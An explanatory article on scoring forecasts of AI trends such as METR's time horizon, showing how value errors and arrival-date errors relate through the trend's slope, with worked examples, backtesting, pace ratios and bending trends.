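# Value errors and arrival-date errors in scoring forecasts of AI trends

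## The two ways to score a trend forecast

A trend forecast extends the past growth of a measured quantity into the future. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) extend trends in the computing power that developers use for training, in test scores, and in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Once the outcome is known, one can score the forecast by how far off its value was on a fixed date, or by how many months or years off its predicted date was for reaching a fixed level.

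Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every 12 months, but a forecaster expects it to double every 18. After three years it has doubled three times and reached 8, while the forecaster expected two doublings, to 4, so the forecast value is one doubling too low. The forecaster expected the quantity to reach 8 after three doublings of 18 months each, or 54 months. It took 36, so the forecast arrival date is 18 months too late.

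| Months since the forecast | Actual value | Forecast value | Error in value | Forecast month for reaching the actual value | Error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 | 1/3 doubling too low | 18 | 6 months too late |
| 24 | 4 | 2.5 | 2/3 doubling too low | 36 | 12 months too late |
| 36 | 8 | 4 | 1 doubling too low | 54 | 18 months too late |

The forecaster was wrong only about the growth rate. But the value error and the arrival-date error both grow every year, so neither means much unless the reader knows how far ahead the forecaster was predicting.

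### Log scale, slope and doubling time

Measuring a forecast's miss in doublings rather than plain units suits quantities that grow by multiplying. *Why does log-transformation unbend the plot of exponential growth?*, a MathBench teaching page from the University of Maryland, uses bacteria as its example. A population that doubles from 1 cell to 2, then 4, then 8 adds more cells each time, so its curve steepens on an ordinary chart. On a logarithmic (log) scale, each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are equally spaced and steady doubling becomes a straight line.

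Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, drew the best-known line of this kind in 1965, for the number of components on a chip. According to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), he had only a handful of data points. He plotted them on a log scale, where a straight line means a constant growth rate. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* reports that the average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, which is about 24.6 doublings, or one every 2.03 years on average. On an ordinary axis tall enough for the 2021 figure, the first four decades would look almost flat, whereas a log axis gives every doubling the same height.

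In symbols, with *y* for the quantity and *t* for time in years, the straight line is

log₂ *y*(*t*) = *a* + *b*·*t*

The logarithm has base 2 so that one unit on the axis is one doubling. The slope, *b*, is in doublings a year, and 1/*b* is the doubling time. Transistor counts had a slope of about 0.49. In the opening example, the actual slope was 1 and the forecast slope was two thirds.

Errors on this scale are ratios. Forecasting 4 when the actual value is 8 counts as the same error as forecasting 4 million when the actual value is 8 million. On a linear scale, the second error would be a million times the first, and the latest and largest values would dominate any average over several dates.

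### METR's time horizon, and the line through it

METR, a research non-profit, publishes the time horizon, the AI measure that forecasters now extrapolate most often. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled professionals on software and research tasks, which ranged from picking out a shell script from a list (3 seconds) to speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-chip code (8 hours). They then ran AI systems on the same tasks and, for each system, fitted a curve of its chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives an estimate of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The time horizon measures the difficulty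 of tasks, not how long a system can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude.

The method estimates each system's horizon without using release dates, so it is an empirical finding that the logarithm of the horizon rises nearly linearly with release date. Kwa and colleagues regressed that logarithm on release date and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days.

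OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, it would double about 3.5 times in two years and reach about 21 hours in spring 2027. Reaching a working month of 167 hours, which is 91 times o3's horizon, would take 6.5 doublings, or until about the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues arrived at a somewhat later central date, mid-2029, because o3 lies above their fitted line. The 207-day doubling time dates from 2025 and is no longer current. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that METR kept before its November 2026 update.

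The usual way to forecast an AI trend is to extend a straight line on a log scale. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, list trend extrapolation as one of four main quantitative methods, alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Forecasters use the straight line partly because it fits the data and partly because it is convenient. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures time horizons of systems that answer without writing out their reasoning, compared three shapes. The exponential, which is the straight line on a log scale, explained 87% of the variance. A hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, explained 82%, and a straight line on an ordinary scale explained 46%. These results rule out the line on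 an ordinary scale but barely separate the exponential from the hyperbola. The analysts chose the exponential because the hyperbola's date of infinity changed widely whenever they resampled their data, and because a doubling time is easy to report. METR rejects S-shaped curves for a similar reason. As long as growth shows no sign of slowing, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes a competing hypothesis to the exponential. A good fit to past data is weak evidence about the future, which is why scoring the forecasts matters.

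### The vertical gap and the horizontal gap

Draw the forecast and the actual course of the quantity on one log chart, with time running to the right. At any date the two lines lie some distance apart vertically. That distance is the value error: the forecast value minus the actual value, counted in doublings. At any level they lie some distance apart horizontally, and that is the arrival-date error: the forecast date for reaching the level minus the actual date. If *F*(*t*) and *A*(*t*) are the base-2 logarithms of the forecast and actual values at time *t*, and *T*<sub>F</sub>(*L*) and *T*<sub>A</sub>(*L*) are the times at which forecast and reality reach level *L*, then

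value error at *t* = *F*(*t*) − *A*(*t*)

arrival-date error at *L* = *T*<sub>F</sub>(*L*) − *T*<sub>A</sub>(*L*)

A positive value error means that the forecast was too high, and a positive arrival-date error means that it was too late. The two errors therefore usually have opposite signs when the quantity is rising. The forecaster who expected a doubling every 18 months has a value error of −1 doubling after three years and an arrival-date error of +18 months for the level of 8. A forecaster who expected a doubling every 9 months would have predicted 16 for that date and predicted that the quantity would reach 8 at month 27, giving errors of +1 doubling and −9 months. The value errors are equal in size, but the first date error is twice as large as the second because a doubling takes 18 months in the first forecast and 9 months in the second.

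Much of the forecasting literature subtracts in the opposite order, so its errors have the opposite sign. In *tsCV*, a widely used R function documented by Hyndman, the error is the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low.

Most new AI systems are weaker than the best one already available, so the "actual value" used to score a forecast of AI progress is usually the frontier, the best value that any system has reached by a given date. Poleg plots METR's data this way in *The Task Horizon*, as a running maximum over 26 systems. The frontier never falls, and it rises in jumps. If systems with horizons of 60, 45 and 130 minutes come out in January, May and September, the frontier stays at 60 minutes until September and then jumps to 130.

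A milestone is a fixed level of the quantity, and a forecaster predicts when the quantity will first reach it. In the example just given, milestones of 61 minutes and two hours both arrive in September. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable systems, since it skips some releases and publishes others late. A frontier drawn from its data therefore covers only the systems it measured, and an unmeasured system may have passed a milestone earlier.

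The heights on the chart are estimates too. METR's published horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa later wrote in a METR note that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, which is almost a doubling. Equal distances on the log axis also may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR has since changed the measure. Newsroom America reports that its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

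### Backtests

A forecast of the future can't be scored until its date or milestone arrives, and Sarma and colleagues complain that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration. A backtest avoids the wait by forecasting from a past date, called the forecast origin. The tester hides all data from after that date, makes the forecast from the remaining data and compares it with what happened. Hindsight can still affect the result, because the tester knows how things turned out and may have picked the method with that in mind.

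Testing a method from only one forecast origin is unreliable because an outlier or a sudden shift in level near that date can make a poor method look better than a suitable one, as Svetunkov (2025) explains in *Rolling Origin*. His remedy is the rolling-origin backtest, which repeats the test from successive origins. In his example, which uses a series of 25 observations, the tester fits the method to the first 15 and forecasts the next three, then adds one observation at a time, refitting and forecasting three ahead, until the method has been fitted to the first 22. The eight origins give 24 errors. A variant drops the oldest observation each time a new one is added, which keeps the fitting sample the same length. Such choices affect the results, and in a 2000 review Leonard Tashman complained that forecasting researchers had not formally analysed them, which made accuracy studies hard to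 replicate. Neighbouring origins also share most of their data, so eight origins provide less evidence than eight separate tests would. This problem is worse for AI series because they are short.

Svetunkov's procedure and Hyndman's function both group errors by the number of steps ahead. Both measure the vertical gap between forecast and outcome, so without changes they give only value errors. To get arrival-date errors, the tester also has to choose some levels, calculate the date *t* = (log₂ *L* − *a*)/*b* at which each fitted line crosses each level *L*, and look up when the frontier reached that level. If the frontier has not reached a level by the end of the data, the error is censored, because the tester knows only that the true date falls after the data ends.

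### The question behind each score

A trend forecast can predict a value at a fixed date, such as what AI systems will be able to do by the end of next year. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from the research organisation Epoch AI, extends current trends to 2030 and examines what they would mean for software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a smaller forecast of the same kind, with a straight line through the log horizons of ten GPT models that runs to the end of 2030. Value error is the natural way to score both forecasts.

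The question "When will AI systems be able to do a month-long task?" fixes the level of ability and asks for a date. Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their milestone partly because new employees start to be worth their wages after about that long, so a system with a one-month horizon might pick up the context of a job as a person does. Kwa later called the long-run slope and the date of the one-month horizon the most important numbers in the study, ahead of any particular system's horizon. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, extends its trend lines to the dates when they cross a working day, week, month and year, and reports the spread of those dates as well as the spread of the paths.

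Whether a forecast's value or its arrival date matters more depends on the decision it informs. A company deciding this autumn which safeguards next year's systems will need already has its date and needs to forecast the value. A ministry that needs three years to bring in a rule has to know whether the milestone it is preparing for is at least three years away. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to tie their plans to observable triggers, such as the first systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own. Such triggers are milestones, so planning for them requires forecasts of arrival dates. If a forecasting method is typically half a doubling off, the ministry can make little use of that figure until someone converts it into months, and the method with the smaller error in doublings may not have the smaller error in months.

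## How the steepness of a trend converts value error into timing error

A forecast that is half a doubling too low is a year late on a trend that doubles every two years, and two months late on a trend that doubles every four months. The timing error is the value error divided by the slope. The forecast and actual trends usually have different slopes, and the gap between them changes over time, so a scorer can easily use the wrong gap or slope.

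### The formula and its two versions

Suppose the forecast and the actual course are both straight lines on a log scale, ignoring the scatter in real measurements, which causes timing errors of its own. Let *b*<sub>F</sub> be the forecast's slope and *b*<sub>A</sub> the actual slope, both in doublings a year. Let *L* be the milestone's value on the log scale, *T*<sub>A</sub> the date when the quantity reaches it, and *T*<sub>F</sub> the forecast date.

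Suppose the forecast is too low. At *T*<sub>A</sub> the quantity stands at *L*, but the forecast line is still below it, at *F*(*T*<sub>A</sub>). The forecast line has *L* − *F*(*T*<sub>A</sub>) doublings left to climb. At *b*<sub>F</sub> doublings a year, the climb takes (*L* − *F*(*T*<sub>A</sub>))/*b*<sub>F</sub> years, which is the arrival-date error. The distance left to climb is also the value error on that date with its sign reversed, so

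arrival-date error = −(value error at *T*<sub>A</sub>) / *b*<sub>F</sub>

The same error follows from the forecast date. At *T*<sub>F</sub> the forecast line stands at *L*, and the actual line has already gone *A*(*T*<sub>F</sub>) − *L* doublings past it. The actual line climbs at *b*<sub>A</sub>, so it passed *L* that many doublings divided by *b*<sub>A</sub> earlier:

arrival-date error = −(value error at *T*<sub>F</sub>) / *b*<sub>A</sub>

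Both versions also hold for a forecast that is too high.

The opening example, in which a quantity doubles every 12 months and a forecaster expects 18, provides a check. The quantity reaches the milestone of 8 at month 36, when the value error is −1 doubling. Dividing the size of that error by the forecast slope of 2/3 doublings per year gives 1.5 years, or 18 months. The forecast reaches 8 at month 54, when the quantity has doubled 4.5 times and the forecast three times, so the value error is −1.5 doublings. Dividing its size by the actual slope of 1 doubling per year also gives 18 months.

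A scorer who mixes the versions gets the correct delay for a different milestone. Dividing the gap at month 36 by the actual slope gives 12 months, which is the delay for a milestone of 4, forecast for month 36 but reached at month 24. Dividing the gap at month 54 by the forecast slope gives 27 months, which is the delay for a milestone of 22.6, forecast for month 81 but reached at month 54. The mistake matters little when the two slopes are close and most when the forecaster's main error was the slope.

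The mistake is easy to make because the published doubling time usually describes the actual trend. Dividing the gap between the latest measurement and an old forecast for that day by the trend's current slope gives the time since the trend passed the forecast value. To find how late the forecast placed the level just reached, the scorer needs to divide by the forecast's own slope.

Forecasts that are too high also raise a practical difficulty. On the forecast date, the quantity has not yet reached the milestone. The scorer can measure the value error that day, but converting it into a timing error means dividing it by the trend's slope between then and the day the quantity reaches the milestone. That slope is not yet known, so any timing error calculated on the forecast date is another forecast.

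### A tenfold error in months

A tenfold error is log₂ 10, or about 3.32, doublings. The months in this table were calculated by multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time, and do not come from any published estimate.

| Doubling time | Slope (doublings a year) | Timing error from half a doubling | Timing error from a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.5 | 12 months | 80 months |
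| 12 months | 1 | 6 months | 40 months |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.5 months | 23 months |
| 4 months | 3 | 2 months | 13 months |

The first row is close to the historical pace of transistor counts. The 7-month row is roughly the time-horizon trend Kwa and colleagues measured in 2025, and the 4-month row matches later estimates of the same trend.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that announced the time-horizon study, uses this property to defend its dates. It argues that if the absolute measurements were off by a factor of 10, the arrival time would change by only about two years, which agrees with the 23 months in the table. But that defence depends on the slope, for which the post reports confidence only in a range of about one to four doublings a year. A tenfold error shifts the arrival date by 40 months at one doubling a year and by 10 months at four.

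METR's published interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans 3.5 doublings, which converts to about 24 months of progress at a 7-month doubling time or 14 months at a 4-month one.

Conversely, a modest timing error on a steep trend can hide a large value error. If a trend doubles every four months, a forecast that is six months late is 1.5 doublings too low, so the actual value is 2.8 times the forecast. If the trend doubles every 24 months, the same forecast is only a quarter of a doubling too low, and the actual value is 19% above it.

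### Wrong starting level, wrong slope

A straight-line forecast can start at the wrong level, climb at the wrong rate, or both. Let *s* be the value error at the forecast origin, in doublings, and let *w* be the time from the origin until the quantity reaches the milestone. The gap between the lines changes by *b*<sub>F</sub> − *b*<sub>A</sub> doublings every year, so at the actual arrival date the value error is *s* + (*b*<sub>F</sub> − *b*<sub>A</sub>)·*w*. Dividing by the forecast slope and reversing the sign gives

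arrival-date error = −*s*/*b*<sub>F</sub> + (*b*<sub>A</sub>/*b*<sub>F</sub> − 1)·*w*

If the forecast has the right slope, the second term is zero and the forecast is late or early by the same number of months for every milestone. If it has the right starting level, the first term is zero and the timing error is proportional to the time from the start of the forecast to the milestone.

In an appendix to the time-horizon study, Kwa and colleagues compared errors in the starting horizon with errors in the doubling time, using OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would take about 8 more doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. Doubling the doubling time would delay the milestone by another 4.8 years, while halving the starting horizon would delay it by only 0.6 years. The starting horizon would have to be wrong by a factor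 of about 256 to cause as long a delay as a doubling time that is wrong by a factor of two.

That comparison depends on how far away the milestone is, so the table repeats it for two nearer milestones. Only the last row uses the study's figures, converted into months. The other rows apply the same arithmetic.

| Milestone | Doublings above 39 minutes | Wait at 218 days per doubling | Added delay if the doubling time is twice as long | Added delay if the starting level is half as high |
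|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 7 months |
| 8 hours | 3.6 | 26 months | 26 months | 7 months |
| 167 hours | 8.0 | 57 months | 57 months | 7 months |

For a milestone less than one doubling away, estimating the current level at half its true value shifts the predicted arrival date more than estimating the doubling time at twice its true value. Forecasters should therefore put the most effort into measuring today's systems when predicting when systems will pass the next round number, and into estimating the slope when looking five years ahead.

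Many disputes about what the time horizon measures are about the trend's level. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons at an 80% success rate. These were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons but had almost the same doubling time, 204 days against 207. Because the trend lines are nearly parallel, systems reach any given task length 13 to 17 months later at 80% reliability than at 50%. Changing whose working time counts has a similar effect. On a small set of METR's own programming issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Measuring horizons in maintainers' time would lower the line by that factor, which delays every milestone by 16 to 28 months at the 207-day doubling time.

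Changing the type of task can shift the trend line further. In a note on limitations for METR, Kwa (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software tasks. If both horizons grow at the same rate, the computer-use horizons trail the software horizons by three to nearly four years. If the rates differ, the lag would grow or shrink over time.

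Measurement error affects the slope when it is larger at one end of the data than at the other. This happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for which annotators had estimated the working time. For issues marked as taking under 15 minutes, the annotators' range translated into an average of 3.9 minutes, but METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on the four they tried. For issues in the one-to-four-hour range, the estimate nearly matched the contractors' times. Underestimating the time for only the short tasks lowers the horizons of the older, weaker systems and barely changes those of the newer ones, so the line becomes steeper. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for systems from 2024 on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' estimates explain at least part of the difference.

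By contrast, an error that affects all systems alike leaves the slope unchanged. If METR's sample of tasks were easy for AI systems, every horizon would be too long by roughly the same factor. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than the horizon of any one system.

The choice of slope has moved published dates by more than any plausible error in level would. When METR fitted the trend to data from 2024 and 2025 alone, the date for month-long tasks moved about 2.5 years earlier, which is more than the shift METR estimated for a tenfold measurement error. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, projects a one-month horizon in 2030 from the longer trend and in 2027 from the recent one.

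Errors in the starting level and the growth rate can also cancel. Suppose a quantity doubles every 12 months, and a forecaster starts one doubling too low but expects a doubling every 9 months. The forecast is six months late for the level the quantity reaches after one year, on time for the level it reaches after three years, and nine months early for the level it reaches after six. Anyone who scored only the three-year milestone would conclude that the forecaster had understood the trend. Scoring two milestones well apart would reveal the error in the growth rate.

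### The pace ratio

Some graders divide the two waits instead of subtracting one from the other. The pace ratio is the time that a forecaster allowed for a stretch of progress divided by the time it took, so a ratio below 1 means that reality was slower. If the forecast starts at the right level and the milestone is *D* doublings higher, the forecaster allowed *D*/*b*<sub>F</sub> years and the progress took *D*/*b*<sub>A</sub> years. The *D* cancels:

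pace ratio = *b*<sub>A</sub> / *b*<sub>F</sub>

In the opening example, the forecaster allowed 54 months for the climb to 8, which took 36, so the pace ratio is 1.5. The forecaster allowed 180 months for the climb to 1,024, which took 120, so the ratio is again 1.5, even though the arrival-date error grew from 18 months to 60. The pace ratio is attractive to graders because it doesn't depend on how far ahead the forecaster was looking. The arrival-date error is the actual wait multiplied by the pace ratio minus 1, as in 36 × (1.5 − 1) = 18.

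All of this requires the right starting level. Suppose the forecast starts *s* doublings too high. After *t* years the quantity has climbed *b*<sub>A</sub>·*t* doublings from its true starting point, but the forecaster had already credited it with the first *s* of those at the outset. The forecaster therefore allowed only (*b*<sub>A</sub>·*t* − *s*)/*b*<sub>F</sub> years for reaching the present level, and the measured ratio is

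measured pace ratio = *b*<sub>A</sub>/*b*<sub>F</sub> − *s*/(*b*<sub>F</sub>·*t*)

The second term is very large at first and shrinks over time. In the following example, the forecaster predicts the slope exactly, at one doubling a year, so a fair measure of pace would be 1 throughout.

| Months since the forecast | Measured pace ratio if the forecast started one doubling too high | Measured pace ratio if it started one doubling too low |
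|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 2 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A reader who followed the middle column from year to year would think that progress had stalled and then picked up, although it ran at a constant rate. Using the ratio to adjust a schedule makes the forecast worse. Suppose the forecaster in the middle column predicted a milestone for month 60. At month 24 the measured ratio is 0.5, and stretching the whole schedule to match moves the milestone to month 120. It will actually arrive at month 72, because the wrong starting level delays every milestone by the same 12 months, which is one doubling time.

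*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) grades the scenario by pace ratios. One of the quantities it grades is uplift, or how much AI speeds up software research on AI itself. Nobody can observe uplift directly, and after publishing the scenario the project lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. The pace came out at 17%, which a writer at Second Thoughts took to mean that uplift was 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in the comments. Kokotajlo explained that the slope was similar to what they had expected, but the whole line was lower.

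Lifland added that the calculation compared a best guess for February 2026 with the unrevised estimate for April 2025. If the slope was exactly right, a ratio of 0.17 after those ten months means that the starting estimate was about eight months of progress too high. Correcting that error would delay later forecast dates by eight months, whereas reading the 17% as a speed would multiply every remaining wait by six. The uplift estimates are too rough to confirm that the slope was right, so the eight months only illustrate how much the interpretation of the ratio matters.

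A grader can avoid the distortion by measuring each line's progress from its own starting point and reporting the error in the starting level separately. This requires a revised estimate of the starting level, which the authors had in the uplift case.

### Trends that bend

When a trend line bends, it has no single slope, but the formulas still work if the gap is divided by the average slope between the two arrival dates. That slope comes from the forecast for a gap measured at the actual arrival date, and from the actual trend for a gap measured at the forecast date. If the trend has steepened by then, a given value error converts to fewer months than the original slope would suggest, and if it has flattened, to more.

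An accelerating curve in the original AI 2027 timeline model shows how far the shrinking can go. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out its equation. The model starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in 2025. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The waits form a geometric series, so *n* doublings take

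4.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) months

However large *n* becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months. On this curve the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start.

Suppose reality follows this curve and a forecaster uses the same rule but starts from 7.5 minutes, so the forecast is one doubling too low at every date. Reality reaches a milestone of 256 hours, about a month and a half of work, after 10 doublings, which take 29.3 months. The forecaster expects 11 doublings, which take 30.9 months. A value error of one doubling therefore produces a timing error of 1.6 months, compared with 4.5 months on a straight line with a 4.5-month doubling time.

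titotal regards this insensitivity as a defect. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the published simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for AI systems that outperform the best human programmers was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. (The simulation mixes this curve with an ordinary exponential and adds other effects.) On the accelerating curve alone, a start 60 billion times lower delays the 256-hour milestone by only 15 months. On the straight line it would add more than 13 years. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes a few mistakes but rejects most of the criticisms and denies that the model is bad overall.

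The result depends on the model tying acceleration to the number of doublings since the forecast began, which gives a forecaster who starts lower the same rapid speed-up. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, which gives the group's own reason for expecting acceleration, argues that an AI system needs fewer new skills to go from a horizon of a year to one of 100,000 years than from a second to a day, because general skills such as planning carry over to projects of any length. That makes the speed of growth depend on the horizon already reached. A forecaster who starts from 7.5 minutes would then be on an earlier and slower part of the same curve, where the doubling to 15 minutes takes 5 months, and every later milestone would slip by those 5 months. The value error starts at one doubling but has grown to 2.6 doublings when the quantity reaches 256 hours. The formula holds in both cases, but they differ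 in how much a starting error has grown by the date on which the scorer measures the gap.

Forecasters have little data on how strongly the trend bends, and the bend can matter more than everything else. The METR note on limitations points out that in a later AI Futures model, changing one parameter, which sets how the difficulty of successive doublings changes, can move the predicted arrival of the first system able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

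*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) describes a trend that bends the opposite way. It models the time horizon as a function of training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Under these assumptions, because compute and the horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth would also halve horizon growth.

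When growth slows, the same value error becomes a larger timing error. A forecast that is five times too low is 2.3 doublings behind. With a doubling time of 7 months, it predicts the milestone 16 months late. If the growth rate halves before the quantity reaches the milestone, and the forecast includes the same slowdown, the gap is still 2.3 doublings, but each doubling now takes 14 months and the predicted date is 33 months late.

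Whitfill and colleagues find the same effect between levels of reliability. They feed the model OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, four years later than the 2029 date from simple extrapolation. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years. The 80% line is lower, so more of its climb falls in the slow period, and the lag between the two lines grows by about three years even though the vertical distance between them stays the same. Higher milestones are delayed longer for the same reason.

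The dates are illustrative. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more compute, which would make the slowdown milder or reverse it. The supporting experiment used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope for log horizon against log compute explained 91% of the variation within the families. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the experiment decisive.

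A forecast that levels off can turn a moderate value error into a very large timing error, or give no forecast date at all. Suppose the horizon starts at 2 hours and doubles every 7 months without slowing. A forecaster expects an S-shaped curve that grows at almost the same rate at first but has a ceiling of 100 hours.

| Milestone | Actual arrival | Value error on that date | Forecast arrival | Arrival-date error |
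|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 hours | month 38 | −0.9 doublings | month 61 | 23 months late |
| 99 hours | month 39 | −1.0 doubling | month 86 | 46 months late |
| 167 hours | month 45 | −1.4 doublings | never | undefined |

Between the 90-hour and 99-hour milestones, the value error hardly changes but the timing error doubles, because the forecast curve is nearly flat just below its ceiling. For the working month of 167 hours, the forecast is 1.4 doublings too low, which is less than the tenfold error that METR considered tolerable. However, the timing error cannot be calculated, because the forecaster predicted that no system would ever reach that milestone. Dividing 1.4 doublings by the early slope would wrongly give a timing error of only ten months.

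## When the two scores rank methods differently

When two methods forecast the same trends, the one with the smaller value error often has the smaller arrival-date error too, but not always. The two scores can rank the methods differently when one forecast is too steep and the other too shallow, when the scorer averages over fast and slow trends, or when the forecast lines cross. The algebra and worked figures below are original except where the text names a source, and they compare errors by size, regardless of sign.

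### Where the scores must agree

When two forecasts are both too low on the day a quantity reaches a milestone, the higher one has the smaller value error. If the forecast lines never cross, the higher forecast also reaches the milestone first. Both forecast dates are too late, but the earlier one is closer to the actual date, so the same forecast scores better on both measures.

If both forecasts are too high, the lower one has the smaller value error. Its line also reaches the milestone later, so its date is closer to the actual one. The lines don't have to be straight, as long as they keep rising. A forecast that levels off below the milestone counts as infinitely late. The comparison fails only if both forecasts do this, because then neither gives a date.

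A similar result holds when statisticians apply different scores to a single quantity. A score is consistent for the median if forecasters can expect to score best by reporting the median of what they believe. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) show in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that if two forecasts lie on the same side of the true median, the nearer one does at least as well in expectation under every such score. When the forecasts lie on opposite sides, the ranking can depend on the score. According to *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026), all consistent scores are certain to agree only if the forecasts are correctly specified and one forecaster knows everything the other knows. Two trend lines with different slopes don't meet these conditions, because at least one of them has the wrong growth rate.

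### Too steep against too shallow

Let two forecasts start from the correct level, one with a slope *p* that is too steep and the other with a slope *q* that is too shallow. The actual slope *b* lies between them. The milestone is *D* doublings above the start, and the quantity reaches it after *w* = *D*/*b* years. On that day the sizes of the value errors are

steep forecast: (*p* − *b*)·*w*

shallow forecast: (*b* − *q*)·*w*

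and the sizes of the arrival-date errors are

steep forecast: *D*·(1/*b* − 1/*p*)

shallow forecast: *D*·(1/*q* − 1/*b*)

The value score compares slopes, and the date score compares their inverses, which are doubling times. The value score therefore penalizes steep forecasts more heavily. A steep forecast can be any number of doublings too high, but a forecast that starts at the right level and never falls can be at most *D* doublings too low. The date score penalizes shallow forecasts more heavily, because they can be late by any amount, while a steep forecast can be early by at most the whole wait *w*.

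The steep forecast loses on value when *p* − *b* is larger than *b* − *q*, which means that *b* is below the ordinary average of the two forecast slopes, their arithmetic mean. It wins on date when 1/*b* − 1/*p* is smaller than 1/*q* − 1/*b*. Rearranged, that means *b* is above 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*), the harmonic mean of the two slopes, which is the slope whose doubling time is the average of the two forecast doubling times. The harmonic mean of two different positive numbers is always the smaller of the two means, so there is always a range of actual slopes for which the scores disagree:

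2*pq*/(*p* + *q*) < *b* < (*p* + *q*)/2

Within this range, the shallow forecast scores better on value and the steep one scores better on date. Above the range, the steep forecast scores better on both, and below it, the shallow one does.

Suppose a quantity doubles every 4 months. One forecaster expects it to double every 2.5 months, and another expects it to double every 6.67 months. The milestone is 10 doublings away, so the quantity reaches it at month 40.

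| | Forecast doubling every 2.5 months | Forecast doubling every 6.67 months |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (doublings a year) | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Forecast level at month 40 | 16 doublings | 6 doublings |
| Value error at month 40 | +6 doublings | −4 doublings |
| Forecast arrival at 10 doublings | month 25 | month 66.7 |
| Arrival-date error | 15 months early | 26.7 months late |

The arithmetic mean of the two forecast slopes is 3.3 doublings a year and the harmonic mean is 2.6. The actual slope of 3 falls between them, so the slower forecast has the smaller value error and the faster one has the smaller arrival-date error.

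Choosing another milestone would not change the ranking. At 5 doublings, which the quantity reaches at month 20, every error in the table is half as large. The milestone's distance cancels out of the condition, so adding more milestones on the same two lines does not help a scorer tell which method is better.

How often the two scores rank the methods differently depends on how far apart the methods' slopes are. If the steeper slope is *r* times the shallower, the scores disagree when the actual value falls in a band covering a share (*r* − 1)/(2(*r* + 1)) of the range between the two forecasts.

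| Forecast doubling times | Actual doubling times for which the scores disagree | Share of the range between the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 months | 6.46 to 6.5 months | 4% |
| 4 and 7 months | 5.1 to 5.5 months | 14% |
| 2.5 and 6.67 months | 3.6 to 4.6 months | 23% |
| 3 and 12 months | 4.8 to 7.5 months | 30% |

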